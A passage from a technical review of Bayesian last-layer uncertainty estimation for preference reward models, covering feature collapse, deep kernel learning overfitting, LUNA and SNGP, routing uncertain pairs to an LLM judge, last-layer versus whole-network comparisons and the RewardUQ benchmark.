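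Ordinary training doesn't discourage collapse, because a feature that varies only outside the training data doesn't improve the fit. Weight decay encourages collapse by penalizing the larger weights that such features require. Starting from a pretrained language model helps, because predicting the next word requires details that have nothing to do with preferences. Fine-tuning on comparisons removes that requirement, so it could also remove some of the details. A frozen embedding can also lose details, because it has to compress a response of perhaps a thousand words into one vector.

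### Using the same labels twice

When the same comparisons train both the features and the head, the posterior can be too narrow even for familiar text, because its formula assumes that the features were chosen without using the labels. Suppose the labels of twelve comparisons are coin flips, and the network is flexible enough to memorize them. It learns a feature that is one unit higher in whichever response won, so the head is fitted to twelve wins out of twelve. With λ = 1, the weight has a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.63. For a new pair that differs by one unit in this feature, the head predicts an 84% chance that the response with the higher value wins, but the true chance is 50%.

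Fitting the head to comparisons that weren't used to learn the features avoids this. If twelve fresh coin flips split evenly, the weight is 0 ± 0.5. A developer who takes features from an existing reward model and fits the head to other data also avoids the problem, provided the two datasets don't overlap.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that marginal-likelihood training can overfit more than ordinary training does. This happens even though it seems like a more principled remedy, since it scores a feature map by averaging over all the head weights instead of using the best ones. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features, and the neural-linear model is the special case with a linear kernel. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, the deep kernel model fitted a jagged curve, while an ordinary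 network with the same feature extractor fitted a smoother one.

The CIFAR-10 experiments started from a trained network and either froze it or kept training all of its weights on a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The table gives the average log likelihood per test image; higher is better.

| Treatment of the trained network | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the features, fit the Gaussian process | −1.14 | −1.07 |
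| Train the features and the Gaussian process together | −1.13 | −1.45 |
| Continue ordinary training, no Gaussian process | −2.30 | −2.88 |

Harrison and colleagues had reported that the randomness of small batches kept their variational heads from becoming too narrow. These results agree, since joint training matched frozen features with small batches but was clearly worse with large ones. When Ober and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped images, joint training with large batches scored −0.84, below the −0.70 of the ordinary network it started from.

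The reason for the overfitting is in dispute. For numerical outputs y, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ log det(K + s²I) − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + constant,

where K contains the covariances that the features imply between examples. Up to the factor λ, a linear head gives K = ZZᵀ, with one embedding per row of Z. The first term is a complexity penalty and the second measures fit. Ober and colleagues prove that if training also learns the overall scale of K and the noise variance, the second term equals −N/2 at the optimum for any features, where N is the number of examples. They conclude that the complexity penalty then drives the features, and that the easiest way to reduce it is to make all the examples look alike.

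Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method, object in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) that the best scale depends on the features and the data. Substituting it into the formula brings a measure of fit into the other term. They add that the original argument would also make ordinary Gaussian processes fit nearly straight lines, which doesn't happen. They are right about the algebra, so the penalty does not act alone. But their objection does not refute the measured overfitting, and they accept that marginal likelihood can overfit. One of their suggestions is to maximize the probability of some labels given the others, which rewards prediction more directly.

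Ober and colleagues addressed this by sampling the network's weights too, adding noise to the gradients during training. This raised the deep kernel model's log likelihood from −4.74 to 0.42 when predicting ages from photographs, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10, from −1.13 to −1.11. Sampling all the weights restores the missing variance term, but it requires the extra computation that a Bayesian last layer was meant to avoid.

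### A linear reward on the wrong features

Frozen features that the comparisons never influenced avoid using the labels twice, but they fail in another way if the true reward isn't linear in them. Suppose one feature measures length, with values 0, 1 and 2 for short, medium and long responses. Annotators prefer a medium response to a short or long one 75% of the time. Half of the comparisons pair a medium response with a short one, and the other half pair it with a long one.

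The longer response wins 75% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 25% in the other, or 50% overall, so the best linear weight on length is 0. After 12,000 comparisons, the head predicts a margin of 0 ± 0.02 for every such pair. The true margins are 1.10 and −1.10, about 60 standard deviations away. The head also models the disagreement as label noise, with a predicted probability of 50% for every pair. More labels reduce the epistemic variance but not the error.

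More features would help here, but no finite number removes the problem in general. Once the labels have covered d independent directions many times over, a head with d weights is confident everywhere, including regions with no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this by training the same finite-feature model on a thousand and on a million points from the same distribution. In a gap with no training data, the error bars were wide for the model trained on a thousand points, but for the model trained on a million they were indistinguishable from those where data were plentiful.

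Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, raise the related objection that a variational last layer can only express uncertainty about boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and that it gives every output a Gaussian distribution, which has no skew. They replace it with a hidden layer of random weights followed by a fixed linear readout, and compute the output's distribution exactly with Fourier transforms. In the length example, such a layer could represent a reward that rises and then falls.

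The evidence that this improves on a linear head is mixed. On frozen image features with a hundred classes, the new layer had a calibration error of 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for a variational last layer and 29.3% for a Laplace one. With ten classes the order reversed, with errors of 2.5% for the new layer, 1.9% for the variational layer and 1.3% for the Laplace layer. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the benefit is clearest with many classes, but a preference comparison has only two outcomes. They also test regression with a gap in the data, but there they compare ways of computing a nonlinear Bayesian layer's output and include no linear head as a baseline.

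Their layer also depends on the input only through the features below it, so under map A it would treat the real and the invented citation identically. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores correlations between the hidden units, which they consider crucial for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests with a gap in the data

Regression allows a more controlled test, because an experimenter can remove a known region from the training data and look at the error bars there. Ober and Rasmussen did this for nine standard datasets, using networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units each. They trained the features in different ways and then fitted a Bayesian linear head.

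Severe failures occurred on two datasets, one on ship propulsion and one on the energy use of buildings. These are the average log likelihoods for networks with two hidden layers. The ordinary test points come from the same distribution as the training data, and the gap test points come from the removed region.

| Training of the features | Ship, ordinary | Ship, gap | Energy, ordinary | Energy, gap |
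|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 6.65 | −41.73 | −0.71 | −5.89 |
| Marginal likelihood with weight decay | 8.58 | −12,294.53 | −0.69 | −95.79 |
| Marginal likelihood with an uncertain noise level | 7.96 | −2.29 | −0.54 | −3.87 |

The features that scored best on the ordinary ship data scored by far the worst in the gap. They scored badly there because their error bars were far too narrow, even though their predictions were closer to the truth than those from ordinary training, with a typical error of 0.01 instead of 0.03. The size of the failure is uncertain because the score of −12,294.53 has a standard error of about 7,500.

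Treating the noise level as uncertain prevented the catastrophic failures. It also gives predictions heavier tails, so a better score doesn't prove that the head had more epistemic uncertainty in the gap. This fix doesn't carry over to a Bradley-Terry reward head, which has no separate noise variance to learn.

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, criticize the use of log likelihood here. A model can score well in a gap in the training data by predicting accurately, even if its error bars don't widen. They instead measured how much epistemic uncertainty changed from regions with data to the gap. The neural-linear model's uncertainty rose by 24% on one of six datasets and about 5% on another, and fell slightly on the other four.

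They trace this to the features and examine three ways of training them:

- Ordinary training with weight decay penalizes the larger weights that features would need to behave differently away from the data.
- Training without weight decay leaves that diversity to chance. Some random starting points produce wide error bars in the gap, but most do not.
- Marginal-likelihood training with weight decay has the same bias as ordinary training. Without weight decay, it can keep improving its score just by enlarging the features and shrinking the head's weights.

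Validation data don't reveal the problem. In one example, two models had almost the same log likelihood on held-out data, and the one with no extra uncertainty in the gap scored slightly higher. A developer who tunes a reward model on held-out comparisons from the training distribution could likewise choose the wrong model.

### Auxiliary heads that keep the features diverse

LUNA, a remedy proposed by Thakur and colleagues, changes how the features are trained but keeps the Bayesian regression unchanged. During training, several auxiliary linear heads share one feature map. Each head must fit the data, and the training objective penalizes the squared cosine similarity between the gradients of any two heads' outputs with respect to the input. This discourages the heads from responding to changes in the input in the same way. They therefore agree where there are data and diverge elsewhere,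 which forces the features to retain directions that aren't needed to fit the labels. After training, an ordinary Bayesian head replaces the auxiliary heads.

The table shows how epistemic uncertainty changes from regions with data to the gap. SNGP is the distance-preserving method described below, and the ensemble consists of ordinary networks trained from different starting points.

| Dataset and input with the gap | Neural-linear | LUNA | SNGP | Ensemble |
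|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts, speed relative to length | +24% | +59% | +38% | +27% |
| Concrete, cement content | −6% | +56% | −6% | +121% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer content | +5% | +416% | −3% | +163% |
| Boston housing, number of rooms | −7% | −11% | −11% | −6% |
| Boston housing, share of poorer residents | −6% | +29% | −6% | +19% |
| Boston housing, pupils per teacher | −4% | +61% | −7% | +40% |

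LUNA and the ensemble both widened the error bars in five of the six gaps. The results varied widely between runs, and LUNA's 416% had a margin of ±198 points. Diversity also reduced accuracy somewhat. In the superplasticizer gap, LUNA's typical error was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the standard neural-linear model and 7.5 for the ensemble.

Thakur and colleagues also froze the features and refitted only the head to new data from a gap in the original training data. LUNA's features gave lower errors than the standard ones at every feature count they tried. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep updating a reward head as new comparisons arrive.

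These networks are far smaller than a language model. Text is also discrete, so a version for reward models would have to use gradients with respect to word vectors or an internal layer. Adding more heads is not enough on its own. In Asghari and colleagues' method, for example, the extra heads don't influence the features, so they can't make the features more diverse.

### Features that preserve distance

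Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, address collapse directly. They argue that uncertainty should grow with an input's distance from the training data, which requires two things. The output layer must respond to distance between embeddings, and the embeddings must reflect distance between inputs. If h(x) is the embedding of input x, they require

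L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖,

with L₁ greater than 0. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops trivial changes to the input from moving the embedding too far.

Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), is designed to meet the bounds by limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It also uses residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. If the layer's output, before this addition, scales distances by at most a factor α < 1, the sum keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of every distance. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 32 layers, it ensures only that at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the original distance remains, although a real network may preserve much more.

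The output layer first passes the embedding through fixed random cosine features,

φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b),

where D is the number of features and W and b are random numbers that never change. A linear head on φ then gets a Laplace posterior, exactly as in the earlier derivation. The inner product of two such feature vectors is close to exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2), so an embedding far from all the training data is nearly orthogonal to them and keeps most of its prior variance. A plain linear head behaves differently. Its standard deviation is proportional to the length of the embedding in any given direction, and an embedding of zero has no uncertainty, however unusual the text.

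In Liu and colleagues' tests on images and users' requests to a chatbot, SNGP was competitive with ensembles and better than other single-network methods. The longer article *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important. But SNGP still has a finite number of features, so its error bars vanished in van Amersfoort and colleagues' test with a million points. In Thakur and colleagues' gap tests it did no better than the standard neural-linear model, and its one apparent success, +38%, has a margin of ±64 points. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) says the constraint reduces collapse but leaves open whether other failures remain.

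Distance between texts is useful only if it reflects what matters to annotators. A proof with one wrong sign is very close to the correct proof by most measures, and a distance-preserving network would keep them close. SNGP therefore seems better suited to detecting an unfamiliar topic than a subtle error in a familiar one.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an SNGP-style reward model by using it to decide when to consult DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict and is much slower than a reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, then made one more pass over the data to compute the covariance for 4,096 random features.

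Xu and colleagues' model reads both responses together and outputs a single margin. They chose this design to avoid the prompt-related uncertainty in single scores, but a linear head can also avoid it by using the variance of the margin. A stronger advantage of the joint design is that the network can compare details of the two responses before compressing them. However, it takes more computation. They score each pair in both orders, so four responses require twelve passes through the network instead of four.

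If the epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the model's margin. The table compares this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
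| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, 44% of the judge calls produced 69% of the possible gain. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but selecting pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same running time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541. The uncertainty estimate barely reduced accuracy, since without routing the model was within one percentage point of an otherwise similar model with an ordinary linear head.

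Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where accuracy rose by about 24 points at the highest level of routing, compared with 6 points for chat and 1.5 for safety. The uncertainty may therefore help largely because it is higher for kinds of text that the small training set covered poorly.

The experiment provides little evidence about distance-preserving features, because Xu and colleagues applied the constraint only in the network's last layer. They also did not compare SNGP with a plain Bayesian linear head, or with the simpler rule of seeking a second opinion on the pairs with predicted margins closest to zero. The results establish that the uncertainty is better than chance at finding pairs worth a second opinion, but not that the random features or the constraint is responsible.

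The benefits for policy training were small. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, using the margins within each group as the training signal. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons against a GPT-4 baseline without any calls to the judge during training. Sending the judge the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs raised the win rate to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs. The confidence intervals overlap, extending about two points in each direction. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, uncertainty-based selection beat random selection at all three thresholds, by 0.5 to 1.2 points after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, random selection did better at one threshold.

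## Direct tests of whether the last layer is enough

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning asked how much a network loses when only its last layer is Bayesian, and they gave opposite answers. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and they propose a correction that draws on the earlier layers. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, find no practical loss from ignoring those layers. (This is a different group from the Wilson, Hu and colleagues of the dispute over deep kernel learning.)

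Both papers use the fact that a trained network's output is almost linear in small changes to its weights. Suppose every weight may differ from its trained value by a random Gaussian amount. How much a reward then varies depends on its gradient with respect to the weights, since a weight contributes uncertainty only if changing it would change the reward. For the head's weights this gradient is the embedding z, because r = θᵀz. Write g for the gradient with respect to all the weights below the head. The similarity of two responses is then

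- zᵀz' for the last layer alone;
- zᵀz' + gᵀg' for the whole network.

The sum for the whole network is the neural tangent kernel. In a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, z has 4,096 entries and g has about 7 billion.

### Folding the earlier layers into the prior

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues avoid working with g directly by predicting it from the embedding. They compute both gradients for the training examples and use least squares to find the matrix C that makes Cz as close as possible to g. Putting Cz in place of g turns the whole-network similarity into zᵀ(I + CᵀC)z'. For ratings with noise variance s², the variance of a reward becomes

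zᵀ[(I + CᵀC)⁻¹ + (1/s²) Σzᵢzᵢᵀ]⁻¹z.

(The paper writes A for C and BᵀB for I + CᵀC.) This is the ordinary formula for a Bayesian head, except that the prior covariance of the weights is I + CᵀC instead of I, so the correction is a wider prior over the same 4,096 weights.

The paper's main theorem, that the correction never lowers the variance, follows quickly from this form. CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, so the new prior is at least as wide as the old one in every direction. The data term is the same for both, so the posterior is at least as wide too. But the guarantee compares the corrected head with a plain head whose prior variance is 1. Lowering λ also widens the prior, possibly by more. C widens it by a different amount in each direction, which a single λ cannot do.

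The citation example from the previous section shows what the projection keeps and discards. Let the embedding be a single number, z = u₁a + u₂b, where a is 1 if the response cites a source and b is 1 if the source is invented. No training response cited an invented source, so u₂ stayed at its starting value of 0. The trained network has u₁ = 1 and a head weight of 0.78. Its embedding is feature map A, which gives real and invented citations the same value. Setting u₂ to −2 would produce map B, which distinguishes them.

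The gradient with respect to u₂ is 0.78b. It is zero throughout the training data, so least squares finds no trace of it. The gradient with respect to u₁ is 0.78a, which the embedding predicts perfectly, and this raises the prior variance of the head's weight from 1 to 1.61. With a prior variance of 1 for all three weights in the network and the same twelve comparisons as before, the margins have these standard deviations:

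| New pair | Last layer | Corrected last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citation against none | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Invented citation against none | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Real citation against invented | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The correction matches the whole network on the familiar kind of pair and misses nearly all the extra uncertainty on the others.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues discuss this limit in an appendix. They prove that the error in the variance is small if the part of the gradients outside the span of the embeddings is small on both training and test inputs. They then plot the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel for two of their networks and find that a few directions account for most of the kernel. They infer that the part outside the span should be small in practice, though they acknowledge that the eigenvalues don't establish that the embeddings capture those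 directions. In the citation example, the part outside the span is zero on the training data but large on the test pair.

Comparisons raise a further difficulty when some feature never differs within a pair, like the second feature of the earlier worked example. If a developer fits C to differences between paired responses, least squares leaves that feature's column of C undetermined. Adding a ridge penalty, as the paper does for images, sets the column to zero, so the prior is no wider along the feature where extra width is most needed. Fitting C to single responses would help if the feature varies between prompts.

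Once C is known, the correction adds little computation, because scoring a new response requires no gradients. Fitting C, however, requires one gradient per training example, which is a lot to store for a large network. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and show that C can be estimated from a random subset of k examples, with an error that shrinks like 1/√k.

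The correction lowered the plain last layer's log loss on each of five small regression datasets, by 0.03 to 0.29. The gain of 0.17 on Boston housing is doubtful, because the paper's separate test of subset sizes gives losses of 2.79 to 2.83 on that dataset, no better than the plain last layer's 2.78. The correction also helped a model trained on red wines recognize white wines as unfamiliar, raising the detection score from 0.88 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. A variational last layer scored 0.95 without using any gradients from earlier layers. The paper's bandit experiment showed the same pattern more strongly.

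### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit to test whether a program keeps exploring when large rewards are rare. Each round presents a random point in a disk of radius 1, and the program picks one of five actions. One action is safe, with an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four have an average reward of 1.0 inside an inner circle. In the ring outside that circle, one of the four gives a reward of 50, and the quadrant determines which. The papers call the inner circle's radius δ, which is unrelated to the embedding difference. Three quarters of the points fall in the ring when δ = 0.5, but only 2% do when δ = 0.99.

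The table gives cumulative regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, so lower is better. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues ran the plain and corrected last layers themselves and took the other rows from Harrison and colleagues.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 1.20 | 5.30 | 12.10 | 55.8 ± 2.3 |
| Neural-linear | 1.10 | 4.32 | 11.42 | 52.6 ± 2.0 |
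| Linear model on the raw inputs, diagonal covariance | 1.12 | 5.06 | 8.99 | 37.8 ± 2.2 |
| Variational last layer | 0.46 | 2.54 | 4.82 | 24.4 ± 0.7 |
| Corrected last layer | 0.48 | 2.60 | 4.70 | 21.8 ± 1.6 |

The correction cuts the plain last layer's regret by more than half at every δ. At δ = 0.99, the corrected last layer has lower regret than the variational head, but the difference is within the margin of error. The variational head has slightly lower regret at 0.5 and 0.9.

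For comparison with the last column, a program that always took the safe action would score about 104 with these rewards, slightly worse than random. A program that ignored the radius and always took the action matching its quadrant would score about 21, lower than every method in the table. Needless exploration reduces the reward by 0.2 per round, while missing the large reward reduces it by 48.8. The wheel therefore favors wide error bars over accurate ones. This would explain how a crude linear model with no network beats the plain last layer at δ = 0.99. Riquelme and colleagues had shown in a separate linear example that a diagonal covariance can make a program explore too much, but this does little harm on the wheel.

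#### Why a variational last layer closes most of the gap

Variational and neural-linear heads both represent uncertainty only in the weights on the embedding, yet the variational head's regret at δ = 0.99 is less than half as large. The missing gradients from earlier layers cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how the methods train the features and set the width of the posterior.

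The variational head is trained jointly with its features, so they can adapt to the uncertainty calculation. The neural-linear method instead adds its regression to features trained only to reduce prediction error.

The noise variance may matter even more. Where data are plentiful, doubling the noise standard deviation, s, doubles the error bars. The wheel's true s is 0.01. But a network that hasn't yet learned about the ring is wrong by nearly 49 on 2% of rounds, and an estimate of s based on its errors would be about 7. Two methods with identical features could explore very differently if one used 0.01 and the other used 7. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues periodically reset the noise variance to the average of recent squared errors, while Harrison and colleagues learn it during training.

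The networks also differ. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use a network that takes the action as an input and predicts one reward, whereas the neural-linear method of Riquelme and colleagues fits a separate regression for each action. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The corrected head also works within the span of the embeddings, so neither of the two best methods on the wheel can distinguish inputs that the last layer does not. The experiment is good evidence that a plain last layer with a unit prior can be much too confident, but weak evidence that the uncertainty should be placed somewhere other than the last layer. It lacks a baseline that uses a plain last layer with a tuned prior variance.

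Results from chemistry support the same conclusion. *Bayesian Last Layer for Neural Force Fields* applies exact last-layer inference to networks that predict the forces between atoms. It also found that the uncertainties were too small. After a simple recalibration on familiar examples, they were competitive with those of ensembles, even on increasingly unfamiliar configurations. An adjustment fitted only to familiar data would probably not have been enough if the last layer had missed most of the relevant uncertainty.

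### Comparing the kernels by marginal likelihood

Wilson and colleagues first compared the two kernels in theory, scoring each by its marginal likelihood, with the same complexity penalty and measure of fit as in the deep kernel learning dispute. The models differ only in whether K contains zᵀz' or zᵀz' + gᵀg'.

To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that the network's weights are random and untrained, and that the labels are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. They then let the network's width and the number of examples n grow together in a fixed ratio. In this limit, the negative log marginal likelihood per example cannot fall below (1 + ln 2π)/2, about 1.42. With either kernel, it approaches this bound when the width is much larger than n, provided that λ is suitable and the assumed noise variance is below 1.

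A model that ignores the inputs and treats each label as a standard Gaussian draw also scores 1.42, and that model is correct here because the labels are noise. The theorem therefore shows that both kernels can describe noise equally well, but not which of them gives wider error bars to unfamiliar inputs. Random features also cannot exhibit the feature collapse that training causes.

The whole network has an advantage in one case, when the number of examples far exceeds the network's width. A head with d weights can explain at most d independent directions of variation among n labels, and the remaining variation counts as noise. If the assumed noise variance is 0.1, the head's score worsens from 1.42 to 4.77, and the score grows without limit as the assumed variance approaches zero. The whole network can still reach 1.42 because it has more weights than there are examples.

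This regime is common. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a standard image classifier with 2,048 final features and 1.28 million training images, or 626 images per feature. A reward head with 4,096 features trained on the 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback has 15 comparisons per feature. However, the penalty is severe only for a model that assumes almost noiseless labels, and the Bradley-Terry model allows plenty of noise.

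When Wilson and colleagues trained small networks and recomputed the scores, the last layer had a better marginal likelihood than the whole network. They found this on artificial data, two image datasets and several regression datasets, and concluded that the whole network's advantage before training may be an artifact of random weights.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prior is centered on the trained network's own predictions. As the network learns to reproduce the training labels, the measure of fit goes to zero and only the complexity penalty, ½ log det(K + λτI), remains, where K is the kernel matrix and τ is the noise variance. The whole network's K equals the last layer's K plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so at the same λ and τ its penalty can't be smaller, and the last layer must then score at least as well. A kernel with no variance would score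 better still. Because the same labels are used both to train the network that sets the prior and to compute the score, the score favors the narrowest error bars and can't show whether the last layer's are too narrow.

### Tests on trained networks

The experiments are more informative than the theory. To draw one posterior sample, Wilson and colleagues randomly perturb the trained weights, then use gradient descent to refit the linearized network to the training data. The samples agree where the data determine the output and differ elsewhere. The procedure is the same for both models, except that one perturbs all the weights and the other perturbs only those in the last layer.

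Because the procedure assumes noiseless labels, having more examples than last-layer weights would usually determine those weights completely, and every sample would be identical. In practice, the training embeddings vary so little along many directions that gradient descent barely changes the weights in those directions before it stops, so the samples keep their initial spread there. The last layer's uncertainty therefore depends partly on when training stops, whereas a Laplace posterior for comparisons has no such dependence.

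The last layer had the better log loss on seven of nine regression datasets, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also tested four of these datasets (concrete, energy, power and wine) and found that including the earlier layers helped every time.

Wilson and colleagues tested how well an image classifier's uncertainty identifies misclassified images and images from a different dataset. On average, the last layer did slightly better on the misclassified images, and the whole network did on the unfamiliar ones. The scores below are for unfamiliar images, with uncertainty measured by the disagreement between samples.

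| Training data | Last layer | Whole network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 0.918 | 0.895 | Not run |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither model is consistently better. That is fair across all their measures, but on this measure the whole network did better in seven of eight tests, including three not shown here. Its average advantage was 1.8%, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. We would expect a small loss on unfamiliar inputs from the argument about feature collapse.

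The experiment closest to reward modelling used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Wilson and colleagues attached a classification head, fine-tuned the network on 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and measured how well the uncertainty estimates separated correct from incorrect predictions. Each score is given as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Model | Score | Time | Memory |
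|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71.2 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21.0 GB |

The difference of 0.019 is not statistically significant (95% interval about −0.01 to 0.05), but five runs are too few to show that the models are equivalent. The last-layer model took about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory. The experiment did not test unfamiliar text, where a last layer should do worst.

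### Why the answers differ

The papers compare different things under different conditions:

| | Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the plain last layer | Earlier gradients projected onto the embedding | All gradients, without projection |
| Prior | Variance of 1 for each weight | Spread set separately for each model |
| Noise in the labels | Estimated or tuned | None |
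| Main evidence | Log loss, bandit regret, unfamiliar inputs | Log loss after rescaling, misclassified and unfamiliar inputs |
| Language data | None | Film reviews |

Much of the disagreement is about scale. In the regression tests, Wilson and colleagues rescaled each model's variance on held-out data before computing the log loss, which removes any overall underestimate. Their detection scores depend on how the uncertainties rank the inputs, so the overall scale has little effect on those scores either. For two toy problems, they set the spread of the weights by hand, making it two to three times as large for the last layer as for the whole network. These settings are consistent with the view of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues that a last layer's uncertainty is too small when both models start from the same prior. The two groups disagree about whether anything important is still missing after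 rescaling.

An error that scales all of a reward model's uncertainty estimates by the same factor is easier to tolerate than other errors, because it doesn't change which pairs look most uncertain and a multiplier can correct it in a penalty. But a multiplier can't raise a standard deviation of zero or correct a posterior that is too narrow in some directions and about right in others.

Wilson and colleagues go further and suggest that epistemic uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features, not in the features themselves. Their experiments can't establish this, because even their whole-network model is a linear approximation around one trained network. In the citation example, that approximation reaches map B because the output happens to be linear in u₂. Two large networks that learn different features may be too far apart for a linear approximation around one to describe the other.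 Ensembles don't have this restriction, and they scored highest in all four rows of the image table that include them.

Neither paper tests preference data, where the comparison between last-layer and whole-network models could shift in either direction. Many preference labels are nearly random, and Wilson and colleagues' noiseless sampler cannot represent that. But two responses to the same prompt can be far more alike than two film reviews, and their gradients in earlier layers may differ even when their embeddings are almost the same. Reward models that apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights can capture some of that difference. A developer could test the two approaches fairly on such pairs by tuning the prior variance of each model separately on the same comparisons, then checking which model assigns more uncertainty to the pairs it ranks wrongly.

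## Benchmarks: how a Bayesian linear head compares on preference data

The main comparison on preference data is *RewardUQ*, which a group at ETH Zurich released in February 2026. It compares a Bayesian linear head with three other sources of reward uncertainty, using ten base models and three training sets. The linear head had the highest overall score in most settings. But the choice of base model mattered more than the method, and the score depends heavily on accuracy, so the results are better evidence about the base models' features than about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

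### Four ways to get an error bar

Each method gives every response a reward and an uncertainty u, then places bounds at β × u above and below the reward. The methods differ in which weights they train and in where u comes from:

| Method | What it trains | Source of u | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on frozen embeddings | Laplace posterior | 32 billion weights |
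| Small-network ensemble | 20 heads on frozen embeddings, each with two layers of 128 units | Disagreement between heads | 32 billion |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of LoRA weights, each with its own linear head | Disagreement between adapted models | 4 billion |
| Dropout | The policy itself | Disagreement between 20 random masks | 4 billion |

The loss for both ensembles includes a penalty that pulls each member toward its own random starting weights. This keeps the members different where the comparisons don't determine the reward. Of the four methods, only the adapter ensemble has members that compute different embeddings, so only it can represent uncertainty about the features.

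The dropout method has no reward head. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy π then implies a reward:

r(x,y) = c log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π_ref is the policy before training and c is a constant. Tuning chose c = 0.01 for every base model, so a response that training makes 1,000 times as probable gains about 0.07 in reward. Each random mask switches off some coordinates of the embedding just before the policy's output layer, which changes the probabilities and hence the reward.

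The linear head has little computational advantage over the small networks. With 4,096 features, the 20 networks have about 11 million weights in total, while the head's covariance matrix has 17 million entries. The adapter ensemble takes much more computation because it needs eight passes through the language model.

The ETH researchers trained on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), the Skywork preference dataset (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). Six of the ten base models were generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The other four, with 0.6 to 8 billion, were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested on RewardBench and averaged the results over its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

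### The ranking score

As before, a prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Each test pair then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the prediction is confident and whether it is right. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that are both confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrong. With w for the overall accuracy, the ranking score is

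RS_α = (confident-true rate) / (w + α(1 − w)) − (confident-false rate) / ((1 − w) + αw).

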